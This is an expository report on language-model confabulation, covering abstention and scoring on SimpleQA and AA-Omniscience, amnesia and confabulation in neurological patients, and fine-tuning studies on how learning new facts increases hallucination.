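A model that declines more questions will sometimes decline one it would have answered correctly. Kalai and colleagues measured this loss on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA, first with two small OpenAI models. They ran each model without instructions about scoring, then with instructions to always guess because errors carried no penalty.

| Model | Instructions | Right | Wrong | Declined |
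|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | Always guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | Always guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

In the first test, o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini but gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When both had to guess, GPT-5-mini scored higher. When it was free to abstain, GPT-5-mini gave 5.8 percentage points fewer right answers and 55.9 points fewer wrong ones than when it had to guess, so it withheld about one right answer for every ten wrong ones. For most purposes, that is better than guessing. The comparison cannot show which part of GPT-5-mini's training led it to withhold answers.

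A second experiment gave models a way to decline questions without any training. Each of four larger models answered every question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the system gave the first answer. Otherwise, it declined. The shares of wrong answers below are approximations calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Right: usual → with the check | Wrong: usual → with the check |
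|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

The check lowered all four models' accuracy by the usual measure, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. But all four scored higher when a point was deducted for each error. None had an error rate below 5%, the threshold Hendrycks and colleagues set for avoiding hallucination. Agreement between two answers is also weak evidence that either is right, since a model can repeat the same mistake.

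Stating the penalty in the question helped even without the check. With a one-point penalty for errors, stating it raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But when the stated penalty was 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check and would have scored higher by declining every question. They answered too often even with the penalty stated, so better incentives will not be enough unless models also get better at estimating whether they are right.

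### Training a model to be less certain

Developers can also try to train the model itself to hold back when it does not know the answer. Ordinary fine-tuning may work against this, because it teaches the model to reproduce every statement in the example answers confidently, even those its earlier training does not support. *PRISM* (Xu, Zheng and Song, 2026) changes the training so that doubtful statements count differently.

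They first split each example answer into single factual claims and give every sentence a risk score between 0 and 1. If a sentence depends on a riskier one, it takes on the higher score. Training then minimizes

usual loss + λ × average of [risk × −ln(1 − p)]

where the average covers the words that state facts, p is the model's probability for the word in the example answer, and λ sets the strength of the extra term. For a word with a given risk, the penalty is about three times as large at a probability of 90% as at 50%. It applies only if the word is already the model's first choice and would still be its first choice at the lower probability. The aim is thus to reduce the model's confidence in a doubtful word without promoting a different word in its place.

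Xu and colleagues report higher average scores on factual tests for several models. The extra term worked best at low strength because factual gains traded off against general ability. Two of the factual tests supplied five retrieved passages with each question, so they show little about what a model does when it must rely on its weights. The method also does not teach a model to say "I don't know." Xu and colleagues describe a different approach by Huang and colleagues (2025), in which a model can reject a training example that conflicts with what it has learned instead of imitating it.

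### Whether confabulation is inevitable

A language model can avoid hallucinating by declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program that has a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary of the research, makes the same point. Several writers have argued that language models will always hallucinate, and the title of Kalai and Vempala's paper seems to imply this too, but their theorem applies to calibrated models, and a model that may decline to answer does not have to be calibrated in their sense.

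In the birthday example, suppose post-training teaches the model to write "I don't know" instead of guessing about the 20 missing people. The model now makes no errors, but it gives 20% of its probability to a phrase that never appeared in the training text. This raises δ from 0 to 20% and reduces the formula's minimum error rate to zero. The theorem rules out only a model that both matches its training text closely and avoids errors.

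Much of the confusion arises because "calibrated" has two meanings. In the theorem, it means that the model's probabilities match how often statements occur in text. In ordinary use, it means that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. A model that declines whenever it is unsure is badly calibrated in the first sense but can be perfectly calibrated in the second.

Another objection, as *Innovation* (2026) notes, is that Kalai and Vempala's framework defines facts by the source of the training documents and has no separate notion of truth. Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it writes something that is not in Wikipedia, even if it is true. The 2025 argument avoids part of this problem by counting only false statements as errors, though it assumes that the training text contains none. The objection matters little for birthdays, which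 nobody can deduce from other facts, but more for statements that a model could correctly infer.

The claim about grading has less direct support than the theorems. Right-or-wrong scoring certainly rewards guessing, but that does not show how much it contributes to confabulation in current models. OpenAI itself calls evaluation methods only part of the reason that hallucinations persist. Kalai and colleagues compared finished models, but a direct test would require training copies of one model under different scoring rules and comparing how often they decline to answer. GPT-5-mini also fits the theory poorly. It scored lower on accuracy than o4-mini because it declined so often, and OpenAI released it anyway, so a developer can evidently choose to release a model that declines more often even while popular benchmarks penalize it.

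Even with better benchmarks, someone would have to decide how cautious a model should be. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing a meaning for an acronym does much less harm than inventing a capacity limit for an elevator, and users rarely say how sure they need the model to be.

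## Evidence that failing to store and confabulating are separate failures

A model that answers "I don't know" avoids confabulating without learning anything, so confabulation looks like a different failure from the inability to store new information. But Hendrycks and colleagues found both failures in GPT-4 and GPT-5, and the two could still share a cause. If they do, fixing one should also help with the other.

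Neuropsychologists test whether two abilities are separate by looking for a double dissociation, in which brain damage impairs one ability in one patient and the other ability in another. A single patient who can no longer read but still understands speech does not settle the question, because reading may simply be harder and suffer first. If another patient can read but no longer understands speech, a difference in difficulty cannot explain both cases. In language models, a double dissociation would mean that confabulation and storage can each change while the other stays the same.

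Plenty of evidence shows that confabulation can change without a change in storage. Evidence about storage is scarce because no released model is known to store facts from its conversations in its weights. The best substitutes are studies of patients and tests in which a model has the answer in its prompt.

### Measuring knowledge and guessing separately

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark that Jackson and colleagues released in November 2025, has 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Models answer without search or other tools, under instructions to answer only if they are confident, because declining is better than being wrong. A second model sorts the replies into four groups. For a question about the heating value of a type of coke, in millions of British thermal units per short ton, "24.8" is right, "25" is partly right, "28.0" is wrong, and a reply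 that the model doesn't know the figure counts as declining.

The benchmark reports three figures:

accuracy = right answers ÷ all questions

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong + partly right + declined)

index = 100 × (right answers − wrong answers) ÷ all questions

The hallucination rate leaves out every question the model got right. It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one, so a model can have a high rate and still make few errors overall. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 is an example. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current results page of the testing firm behind the benchmark, gives it an accuracy of 68% and an index of 46. The other figures follow from these:

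wrong answers = 68% − 46% = 22% of all questions

questions not answered correctly = 100% − 68% = 32%

hallucination rate = 22 ÷ 32 = 69%

Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller model from 2025, had a hallucination rate of only 26%, but its accuracy was 16%. It therefore gave wrong answers to about 22% of all questions (26% of the 84% it didn't get right), roughly the same share as Fable 5.1, though the two models took slightly different versions of the test. A user would still have had much more reason to trust Fable's answers because, leaving out partly right ones, about 24% of them were wrong, compared with 58% of Haiku's.

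### Accuracy and guessing in current models

The table shows how four recent models scored on version 1.1 of the benchmark, which Artificial Analysis introduced in October 2026. Some of the figures are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 69% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 50% | 17% |
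| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | 4–5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 2% |

In this group, the models that knew the most also guessed the most, but OpenAI's models show that this is not a general rule. At the benchmark's launch, GPT-5 had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%. By the summer of 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had an accuracy of about 59% and a hallucination rate of 92%. Its successor then lowered the hallucination rate to 51% while raising accuracy by 4 points, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026).

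The rate has gone back up in the latest models. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published on November 17, gives 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, up from 50% for GPT-6 Astra on the same version of the benchmark, and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second for accuracy, behind Claude Fable 5.2.

Comparing successive models from one developer is more informative than comparing models from different developers, because successive models are more likely to share training data and methods. These comparisons use the original version of the benchmark, and some figures are again calculated.

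| Earlier and later model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro → Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56% → 55% | 91% → 49% | 40% → 22% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro → Gemini 4 Argon | 55% → 50% | 49% → 15% | 22% → 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol → GPT-6 Astra | 59% → 63% | 92% → 51% | 38% → 19% |
| Claude Fable 5 → Claude Fable 5.1 | 65% → 67% | 64% → 73% | 22% → 24% |

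The clearest case is the change from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their accuracy was almost the same on an older Artificial Analysis leaderboard, but the index rose from 16 to 33 because the newer model gave far fewer wrong answers. Fable 5.1, by contrast, attempted 93.4% of the questions and set a record for accuracy, but its extra wrong answers canceled out the extra right ones and left its index level with Fable 5's (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

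Accuracy in this test depends partly on how often a model guesses. A model that guesses more will sometimes be right by luck, and a cautious model withholds some answers it would have got right, as GPT-5-mini did on SimpleQA. Some of Argon's lower accuracy may therefore come from caution rather than a lack of knowledge. But this trade-off cannot explain GPT-6 Astra's result, because it guessed less than GPT-5.6 Sol and still got more questions right.

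Training can therefore greatly raise or lower how often a model confabulates. None of these models keeps new facts in its weights after release, so differences in storage cannot explain why one model guesses on 92% of the questions it fails to answer correctly and another on 4%.

In October 2025, Khoja and Hiscott predicted that ordinary engineering would fix hallucination, based on the low rates of Claude models. When AA-Omniscience appeared a month later, Jackson and colleagues also found that Claude models had the three lowest rates. A year later, Google's models have the lowest rates among the leading systems, and Fable 5.1 has one of the higher ones. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* says that model's rate is 50% because it tends to answer more often when uncertain. The prediction was probably right that known methods can reduce confabulation, but a developer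 can give up those gains in the next model.

### Reasons for caution about the figures

Argon's rate of 4% comes from a revised set of questions. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported a rate of 15% on September 30, using the original questions. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported the 4% rate on October 28, using version 1.1. In between, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that were too easy or already public, added new ones, and corrected some that were ambiguous or wrong.

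Correcting bad questions would help a cautious model most, because it makes few errors, and bad questions could account for many of them. But GPT-6 Astra's rate only fell from 51% to 50%, and the average model's index fell by 2 points while Argon's rose by 4. Google was still releasing Argon to selected users at the time and may have altered it. Argon had the lowest rate of any leading model on both versions of the test.

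Individual entries can also be wrong. The older leaderboard listed Claude 4.1 Opus at 0%, although its rate at launch was 48%. And a low rate doesn't always mean a model is good. On another older leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, the lowest rate, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that presumably declined to answer nearly everything. A model can evidently know very little and still hardly confabulate, which supports treating the two failures as separate.

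Some evidence seems to contradict the claim that knowledge and confabulation are separate. HalluHard, a benchmark from researchers in Switzerland and Germany, has 950 questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming, with two follow-up questions each. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports that larger models hallucinated less. The hallucination rate fell from 85.1% for GPT-5-nano to 71.8% for GPT-5, and from 79.5% for Claude Haiku to 60% for Claude Opus.

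HalluHard counts false or unsupported claims among everything a model writes, so a model that knows more should do better even if it is no more likely to admit when it doesn't know something. AA-Omniscience's rate, by contrast, considers only the questions a model fails to answer correctly.

### The 5% mark

Hendrycks and colleagues' 5% pass mark applies to SimpleQA, not to AA-Omniscience. When OpenAI released SimpleQA in 2024, two small models both knew few of the answers, but one guessed far more often than the other. GPT-4o mini answered 8.6% of the questions correctly and 90.5% incorrectly, while Claude 3 Haiku answered 5.1% correctly and 19.6% incorrectly, and declined the rest.

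Among larger models, the share of wrong answers has fallen but remains above 5%. It was 61% for GPT-4o in 2024 and 37% for GPT-4.5 in early 2025. Estimates for GPT-5 range from over 30% to about 44%, and Kalai and colleagues report 28% for Gemini 3 Pro.

No leading model appears to have a published SimpleQA result below 5%. The strongest candidate is Gemini 4 Argon, which gave wrong answers to about 2% of all the questions on AA-Omniscience version 1.1. Its rate would also be below 5% if it were calculated only over the questions the model did not answer correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon would be below 5% when all questions are counted, but its rate is 11% when only the questions it did not answer correctly are counted.

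Neither result guarantees a pass on SimpleQA. AA-Omniscience includes an instruction to decline when unsure, whereas SimpleQA normally presents only the question, and a model may be less cautious without the instruction. Errors in the test also matter at such a low threshold. SimpleQA's developers estimated that about 3% of its reference answers were wrong, so a model that answered those questions correctly would be marked wrong. In 2025, Google researchers released SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned set of 1,000 questions, which would be a better choice for a repeat of the AGI test.

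If Argon passed, it would score up to four points more than GPT-5 for retrieval but still score zero for storage. That would directly show, within the AGI framework, that a model can confabulate less without getting better at storage.

### Amnesia without confabulation

People with severe amnesia do not always confabulate. The best-known case is Henry Molaison, whom researchers called H.M. In 1953, the surgeon William Scoville treated Molaison's epilepsy by removing tissue from both sides of the brain, including much of the hippocampus, which is essential for forming new memories. Afterward, Molaison could hold a conversation but forgot it within minutes. He kept his vocabulary and much of what he had learned as a child. When psychologists asked what he had done earlier in the day, he usually said he did not remember, although he sometimes tried to work it out.

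Like a language model, Molaison had a large store of old knowledge and could use the information in front of him, but he retained almost nothing new. He admitted the gaps in his memory, which many models do not.

Confabulation can also fade while amnesia remains, as in Korsakoff syndrome, a memory disorder caused by a lack of vitamin B1, usually after years of heavy drinking. Many patients confabulate in the early stage, and in many of them this fades over the following months, but the amnesia often remains. These patients are in some ways better evidence than Molaison, because we can compare the same person at different times instead of comparing people with different injuries.

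### Faulty checking of memories

Severe confabulation usually follows damage to the lower middle part of the frontal lobes or regions connected to it. A common cause is bleeding from the anterior communicating artery, which runs near this area. The psychologist Morris Moscovitch described one such patient, H.W., in 1989. H.W. said that he had been married for about four months, though he had been married for more than thirty years. He also correctly said that he had four children and that the eldest was in his thirties. When Moscovitch asked how he could have had four children in four months, H.W. answered that they were adopted, and he agreed that this sounded a little strange.

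Moscovitch explained such cases as a failure of strategic retrieval. In his account, a question automatically brings up related memories, and a separate process then checks whether they make sense and fit what else the person knows. This check fails in confabulating patients, so they report whatever comes to mind. Paul Burgess and Tim Shallice proposed a similar account in 1996 after asking healthy people to think aloud as they recalled events from their own lives. These people also often came up with false details, but noticed and corrected them.

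The neurologist Armin Schnider has a narrower explanation. He argues that the brain normally filters out memories that have nothing to do with the present, before a person is aware of them, and that this filter fails in patients who act on their confabulations. One of his patients, a 58-year-old woman, insisted on leaving the hospital to feed her baby, who was by then over 30. Her memory of feeding the baby was real but out of date.

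Schnider tested this idea by showing patients a series of pictures and asking them to pick out any that appeared more than once. Later, patients saw the same pictures in a different order and had to count only repeats within the new round. Patients with ordinary amnesia often missed repeats, but did not wrongly identify many more pictures as repeats in the later round. Confabulating patients increasingly picked out pictures that they had seen only in the earlier round. They had stored the pictures well enough to recognize them, but could not tell which round they came from.

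Other researchers dispute that confusion about time causes confabulation. In 2006, Asaf Gilboa and colleagues argued that it also occurs in patients who do not confabulate. They found that confabulating patients also made errors when retelling fairy tales and Bible stories, which do not depend on when something happened to the patient. That favors a general failure to check memories. Marcia Johnson's source-monitoring account attributes confabulation to errors in judging where a memory came from, such as whether the person experienced an event or only imagined it. Gianfranco Dalla Barba attributes it to a problem in people's awareness of their own past, present and future.

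All of these accounts distinguish confabulation from a simple loss of stored memories, but they differ on what has failed. Researchers also disagree about whether confabulation requires some memory loss. Many confabulating patients have amnesia, and a faulty check would let fewer errors through if the person's memory were perfect.

A patient known as B.G. comes closer to the converse case, in which storage works but false memories still occur. Daniel Schacter and colleagues studied him in the 1990s after a stroke damaged his right frontal lobe. In recognition tests, he identified things he had seen about as often as healthy people did, but he also claimed to remember many things he had not seen. These errors nearly disappeared when the unseen items came from different categories than the ones he had seen, so he seems to have relied on a general sense of what he had seen. His errors were false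 recognition in laboratory tests, however, not invented stories about his life.

### Where the comparison with models fails

Psychologists distinguish spontaneous confabulation, in which patients offer false memories unprompted and may act on them, from provoked confabulation, in which patients offer them in response to questions. A chatbot that invents a birthday when asked is closer to the provoked kind. In 1987, Michael Kopelman found that patients' provoked errors in retelling a story resembled those healthy people make after a week's delay. Provoked confabulation may therefore be a normal response to a weak memory, and the evidence that confabulating is a separate failure from failing to store is strongest for the spontaneous kind.

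Patients and models also respond differently to questions about things that don't exist. Schnider's group asked patients about invented people and places, such as "Princess Lolita" and "Premola", and found no special link between inventing answers to such questions and spontaneous confabulation. This suggests that spontaneous confabulation is not only a matter of filling gaps. Gemma 2 2B, by contrast, answered about 70% of Galeone and colleagues' questions about invented entities. Patients like the woman who wanted to feed her baby mix up real memories, whereas a model asked about a name can produce a date that never appeared beside that name in any text.

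The checks also differ. In Moscovitch's account, the check acts on a memory that has already come to mind, whereas the "known entity" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku respond mainly to the familiarity of a name, so the model may attempt a question whether or not it has the answer. Patients also confabulate after damage to a brain that previously worked normally. A base model has no such normal state to lose, because it learns to continue text first and to decline questions only in later training.

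The cases therefore show that a system can lose the ability to store memories without starting to confabulate. Language models have to be tested directly to find out whether the two failures are separate in them too.

### When the answer is in the prompt

Even a model with perfect storage would sometimes be asked about something it had never encountered. Suppose a model gets 1,000 questions, lacks the answers to 400, and gives a wrong answer to 70% of those. It makes 280 errors. If a new storage method teaches it half of the missing facts and changes nothing else, it lacks 200 answers and makes 140 errors. The method halves the number of errors, but the model is still just as likely to guess when it lacks an answer.

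It is harder to tell whether the model would also make errors about facts it had stored. No released model can be tested on this directly, but a developer can imitate perfect storage by putting the relevant text in the prompt. The model then has the exact wording of the fact, with no delay and no interference from later learning.

Models do very well under these conditions, though not perfectly. In Shenfeld and colleagues' disaster test, the model with the right article in its prompt apparently always got the main facts right but sometimes got details wrong. The software company Vectara has models summarize a document using only what the document contains. The best models in early 2025 added unsupported statements to about 1% of summaries on its original set of short texts. Several of the strongest models exceeded 10% on a harder set with longer texts, which Vectara introduced later that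 year.

HalluHard suggests that errors are more common in realistic work. The benchmark separates references that do not exist from real references that do not support the claim. The Decoder reports results for Claude Opus 4.5 on research questions, with and without web search.

| Type of error | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| The cited source does not exist | 38.6% | 7% |
| The source does not support the claim | 83.9% | 29.5% |

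With search, the model almost never invented sources, but it still often attributed claims to real sources that did not contain them. This is weaker evidence than Vectara's, because the model chose its own searches and may have opened the wrong page or read only part of the right one. Some of the 29.5% may therefore be failures to find the information rather than failures to use it.

Having related text in the prompt can even make a model less likely to decline to answer. In *Sufficient Context* (2024), Joren and colleagues at Google separated questions by whether the supplied passages contained enough information to answer them. Google's open model Gemma gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions when it had no passages, and to 66.1% when it had passages that were related but insufficient. The larger models in the study usually answered correctly when the passages were sufficient, but they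 also often gave a wrong answer instead of declining when the passages were insufficient.

A model can reread a prompt word for word, but it has to recall a fact stored in its weights from a question that may be worded differently, so errors about stored facts are probably more common than these tests suggest. Joren and colleagues' result also suggests a risk for assistants that remember their users. An assistant that knew a nurse worked at Lakeside Clinic, but had never learned her manager's name, might be more likely to make up a name for her letter than one that knew nothing about her job.

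## How learning new facts causes confabulation, and why the two are hard to test apart

The most direct way to give a model a new fact is to fine-tune it on that fact, but this can make the model confabulate more, giving wrong answers to questions it used to answer correctly. A model can also become less prone to confabulation without storing anything new.

In a 2023 talk, the AI researcher John Schulman suggested that fine-tuning can cause confabulation when the example answers contain facts that are not in the model's weights. This trains the model to answer without having the facts, and it may then do the same on other questions.

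### Training on known and unknown facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested this idea on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They used about 82,000 questions built from Wikidata, such as where a person was born. Before any fine-tuning, they had the model answer each question 170 times, using different worked examples in the prompt, and called a fact unknown if every answer was wrong. About a third of the facts were unknown.

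They then fine-tuned the model on sets of 6,142 questions with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions. The model learned the unknown examples much more slowly than the known ones. Test accuracy peaked after 5–10 passes through the data, when the model had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. Leaving out the unknown examples made almost no difference at that point. After 50 passes the model had learned everything, and test accuracy had fallen. A simple formula explained 86% of the variation:

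test accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × share of known examples learned − 8.3 × share of unknown examples learned

Both shares are fractions of the whole training set, so learning an unknown example did about as much harm as learning a known example did good.

The damage was greatest when every training example was unknown. Accuracy on the facts the original model knew best fell from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes. The harm also spread to types of question that were not in the training set. For example, learning where a place is could lead to a wrong answer about who founded a company.

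Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to the unknown examples with "I don't know." These figures are calculated from their results for a training set in which half the facts were unknown.

| Answer given for unknown examples | Length of training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true answer | Stopped early | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| The true answer | 50 passes | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
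| "I don't know" | Stopped early | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
| "I don't know" | 50 passes | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

The new labels reduced wrong answers by about 60% and right answers by 4–7 points. The model therefore confabulated less, but it learned none of the unknown facts.

The experiment does not show whether the model had forgotten the facts it could no longer state or still had them and failed to recall them, because Gekhman and colleagues counted a newly wrong answer as a hallucination in both cases. They also tested only one model.

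### Confident answers about unfamiliar people

Inventing answers may be a side effect of learning facts. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained a small transformer from scratch on biographies of 64,000 invented people. During training, they also tested it on 16,000 people who were not in the biographies.

For people who were not in its training text, a model can do no better than follow the overall frequencies. If 3% of the people in the text live in Cairo, it should give Cairo a probability of 3%. Early in training, the model's predictions matched these frequencies for everyone. Once it began to learn facts about individuals, it also began to give specific answers about unseen people with too much confidence. It was still less confident about them than about people it had seen, so its confidence was of some use in judging which answers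 to trust.

The two-fact matrix described earlier suggests that overlap between keys could cause both invented answers and later forgetting, which would explain why they occur together. The key for an unfamiliar name would partly match a stored key and retrieve someone else's answer at reduced strength. When training then writes a fact under the unfamiliar name's key, the same overlap damages the old fact. Zucchet and colleagues make a related suggestion that storing more people in the same network would make unfamiliar names harder to distinguish and increase hallucination, but they leave this for future work.

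When the model was fine-tuned on new people, its accuracy on the old ones collapsed within about a hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in old biographies helped the model recover but did not prevent the initial drop. The collapse came from the unfamiliar people rather than from further training itself, since training on people the model had already seen but learned poorly caused no collapse and raised its accuracy on them from about 50% to nearly 70%.

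### Wholly unfamiliar types of fact

Fine-tuning a model on a few new facts can do a lot of harm if the training data includes no familiar facts of the same type. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, taught Qwen2.5-1.5B the birth year, death year, field of study and university of 2,000 invented people. They then fine-tuned it on questions about half of these people and tested it on the other half. In comparison runs, they replaced all the training questions of one type, such as birth years, with questions about people the model had never seen.

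Accuracy on the replaced type fell by about half or more, from 54.9% to 25.2% for birth years and from 44.2% to 17.9% for universities. Accuracy on the other three types hardly changed, probably because the training data still contained familiar examples of them. On a set of real-world questions, accuracy fell from an already low 19.9% to between 14.3% and 17.9%. Models with 8 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

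Dang and colleagues then varied the share of new facts within one type. As long as some familiar facts of that type remained, accuracy fell slowly at first. When they removed the familiar facts, even a small number of new ones severely reduced accuracy.

The errors also spread more to questions with similar wording than to questions with similar meaning. The researchers trained the model on reasoning questions about unfamiliar people, such as whether someone's birth year is odd, and tested it on variants of those questions about familiar people.

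| Variant | Share of words in common | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Same question | 100% | 25.6% |
| Same meaning, similar words | 97% | 18.8% |
| Different meaning, similar words ("even" for "odd") | 89% | 16.6% |
| Same meaning, different words | 62% | 6.7% |
| Different meaning, different words | 52% | 5.9% |

Dang and colleagues' remedy, KnownPatch, puts a small number of familiar facts at the end of training. In the hardest test, all the earlier training examples were about unfamiliar people. When familiar examples made up the last 20% of the data, accuracy on known facts came close to that of a model trained only on familiar facts. Shuffling the same examples into the rest of the data worked less well. KnownPatch also helped with types of fact that the final examples did not include. However, they tested only facts the model had known before fine-tuning. Later training can damage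 earlier learning, so the familiar examples may have made the model forget some of the new facts.

They attribute the errors to attention. A model trained on unfamiliar people attended less to the name in a question and relied more on the surrounding words. Limiting how much the attention steps changed during training reduced the errors, which is better evidence for this explanation than the correlation alone. But Zucchet and colleagues found that attention hardly changed while their model forgot, and they reproduced the main pattern in a network with no attention steps.

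Part of the conflict may come from the baseline. Dang and colleagues measured attention to names relative to a model fine-tuned on familiar facts, and such training increases that attention. Some of the decline they report may therefore reflect an increase in the baseline model rather than a decrease in the model they tested.

### Capacity, imitation and interference

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, compared three explanations for the lost facts. They repeated the 2024 design with Qwen2.5-1.5B, using 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. The model's accuracy on other facts it had known well peaked at 93% in the first two passes, while it was learning the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown facts. Accuracy did not fall this way when the training set contained only known facts.

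| Explanation | How new facts cause errors | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Limited capacity | They take up room that old facts need | Damage grows with the number of new facts, whatever their names |
| Imitation | The model gets used to answering without knowing | Any unknown facts do similar damage |
| Interference | They change the model's internal vectors for similar names | Most damage comes from names that resemble familiar ones |

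To test these predictions, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena," from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee." The model learned all the new facts in both cases, but learning a million name-like places lowered its accuracy on real places by 39 points, while learning a million codes lowered it by at most 4.

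They then made 10,000 names of each of four types and measured how similar the model's vectors for these names were, before fine-tuning, to its vectors for real cities.

| Type of name | Similarity to real cities | Loss of accuracy on real places |
|---|---|---|
| Random code | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Name-like, with two pieces replaced by code | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Name-like, with one piece replaced by code | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
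| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The type of answer made little difference. When the researchers used invented country names or codes instead of real countries, the million name-like places still caused a drop of 38–41 points. During training, the vectors for real places also moved about twice as far with name-like places as with codes.

This is strong evidence for interference, but weaker evidence against the other two explanations. The new facts needed little of the model's capacity. Each fact contains about 8 bits because there are about 200 countries to choose from, so a million facts contain about 8 million bits. At Allen-Zhu and Li's rate of 2 bits per parameter, a model of this size can hold about 3 billion bits.

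The imitation explanation could also still be partly right. A model might learn to guess only when a question contains a code, which would leave questions about real cities unaffected. Kaplan and colleagues tested only facts that the model used to know, so their results explain how a model loses facts, but not whether the same training makes it more likely to guess about names it has never seen.

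They also extended the matrix account to many facts at once. In their version, an old fact is more likely to be lost when this ratio is small:

margin ÷ [learning rate × √(number of new facts × average squared overlap ÷ vector length)]

The margin is how far the right answer's score is ahead of the next best before fine-tuning. The formula rests on simplifying assumptions and predicts only which facts are more at risk, not exact rates. It predicts that the model will lose weakly held facts first. In the experiments, accuracy fell by 21 points (from about 64% to 43%) on facts the model had known inconsistently, and by about 13 points on well-known facts.

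### What each remedy keeps and loses

Kaplan and colleagues tested two remedies. The first freezes some of the weights so that training cannot change them. The second is a form of self-distillation. The researchers first train the model for one pass on known facts, so that it learns the question format, and save a frozen copy. They then continue training on the full set, with a penalty that keeps the model's answer probabilities close to those of the copy. Unlike the teacher in Shenfeld and colleagues' method, the copy gets no extra information in its prompt and serves only to limit change.

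| Training | New facts learned | Old facts kept |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward weights only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention weights only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| All weights, with self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| All weights, known facts only | None taught | 95.8% |

Freezing everything except the attention weights protects old facts by preventing the model from learning new ones, so it suits a developer who only wants to teach a format or a tone. Training the feed-forward weights alone did as much damage as training everything, which favors Zucchet and colleagues' account in the dispute about attention. This evidence is not conclusive, because frozen attention weights can still produce different attention when the vectors they receive change.

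With self-distillation, the model learns most of the new facts and keeps most of the old ones. Its score on new facts is about one point lower than without self-distillation, it learns somewhat more slowly, and its score on old facts still falls 2 points from its peak. A stronger penalty on changes to the model's answers protected more old facts but considerably delayed learning the new ones. Methods that limited changes to the weights instead did much worse, and none kept more than 84% of the old facts. The penalty worked equally well when it covered only the 76 most likely tokens at each position, but not when it covered 76 random ones. It seems to work mainly by preserving the model's ranking of plausible answers.

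In two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, self-distillation reduced the loss of old facts from 11–12 points to 2–3. Models of that size may need stricter freezing, with only one of the attention matrices left trainable.

The researchers also fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter model on 15,000 ordinary instructions. It then correctly answered 79.5% of a set of factual questions with normal training, 85.2% with self-distillation and 86.0% when only the attention weights were trained. A larger model compared its replies with reference answers and preferred the replies 50.5% of the time with normal training, 52.3% with self-distillation and 47.2% with attention-only training, so freezing the other weights may have lowered quality somewhat. However, Kaplan and colleagues taught all the new facts in a single run, and a lasting memory would need the same protection over many runs.

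Training only on well-known facts reduced accuracy on very weakly known ones from about 15% to 5%. The training included no new facts that could have displaced them, so a model can apparently lose access to weakly known facts just by training on well-known ones.

### No record of where a fact came from

A person who remembers that a shop has moved can often also remember who said so and roughly when. Ordinary training leaves no such record in a model, because each example slightly changes weights shared with many other examples, and nothing marks which example made which change.

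The weights that store a model's facts also produce the signals that indicate whether it has learned something, such as the "known entity" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku and the model's confidence in an answer. Training that adds facts can therefore change these signals too. After learning which country Bergadena is in, a model might treat the name as familiar and make up a population for it. None of these experiments tested that directly, but it would follow from how the Claude features work.

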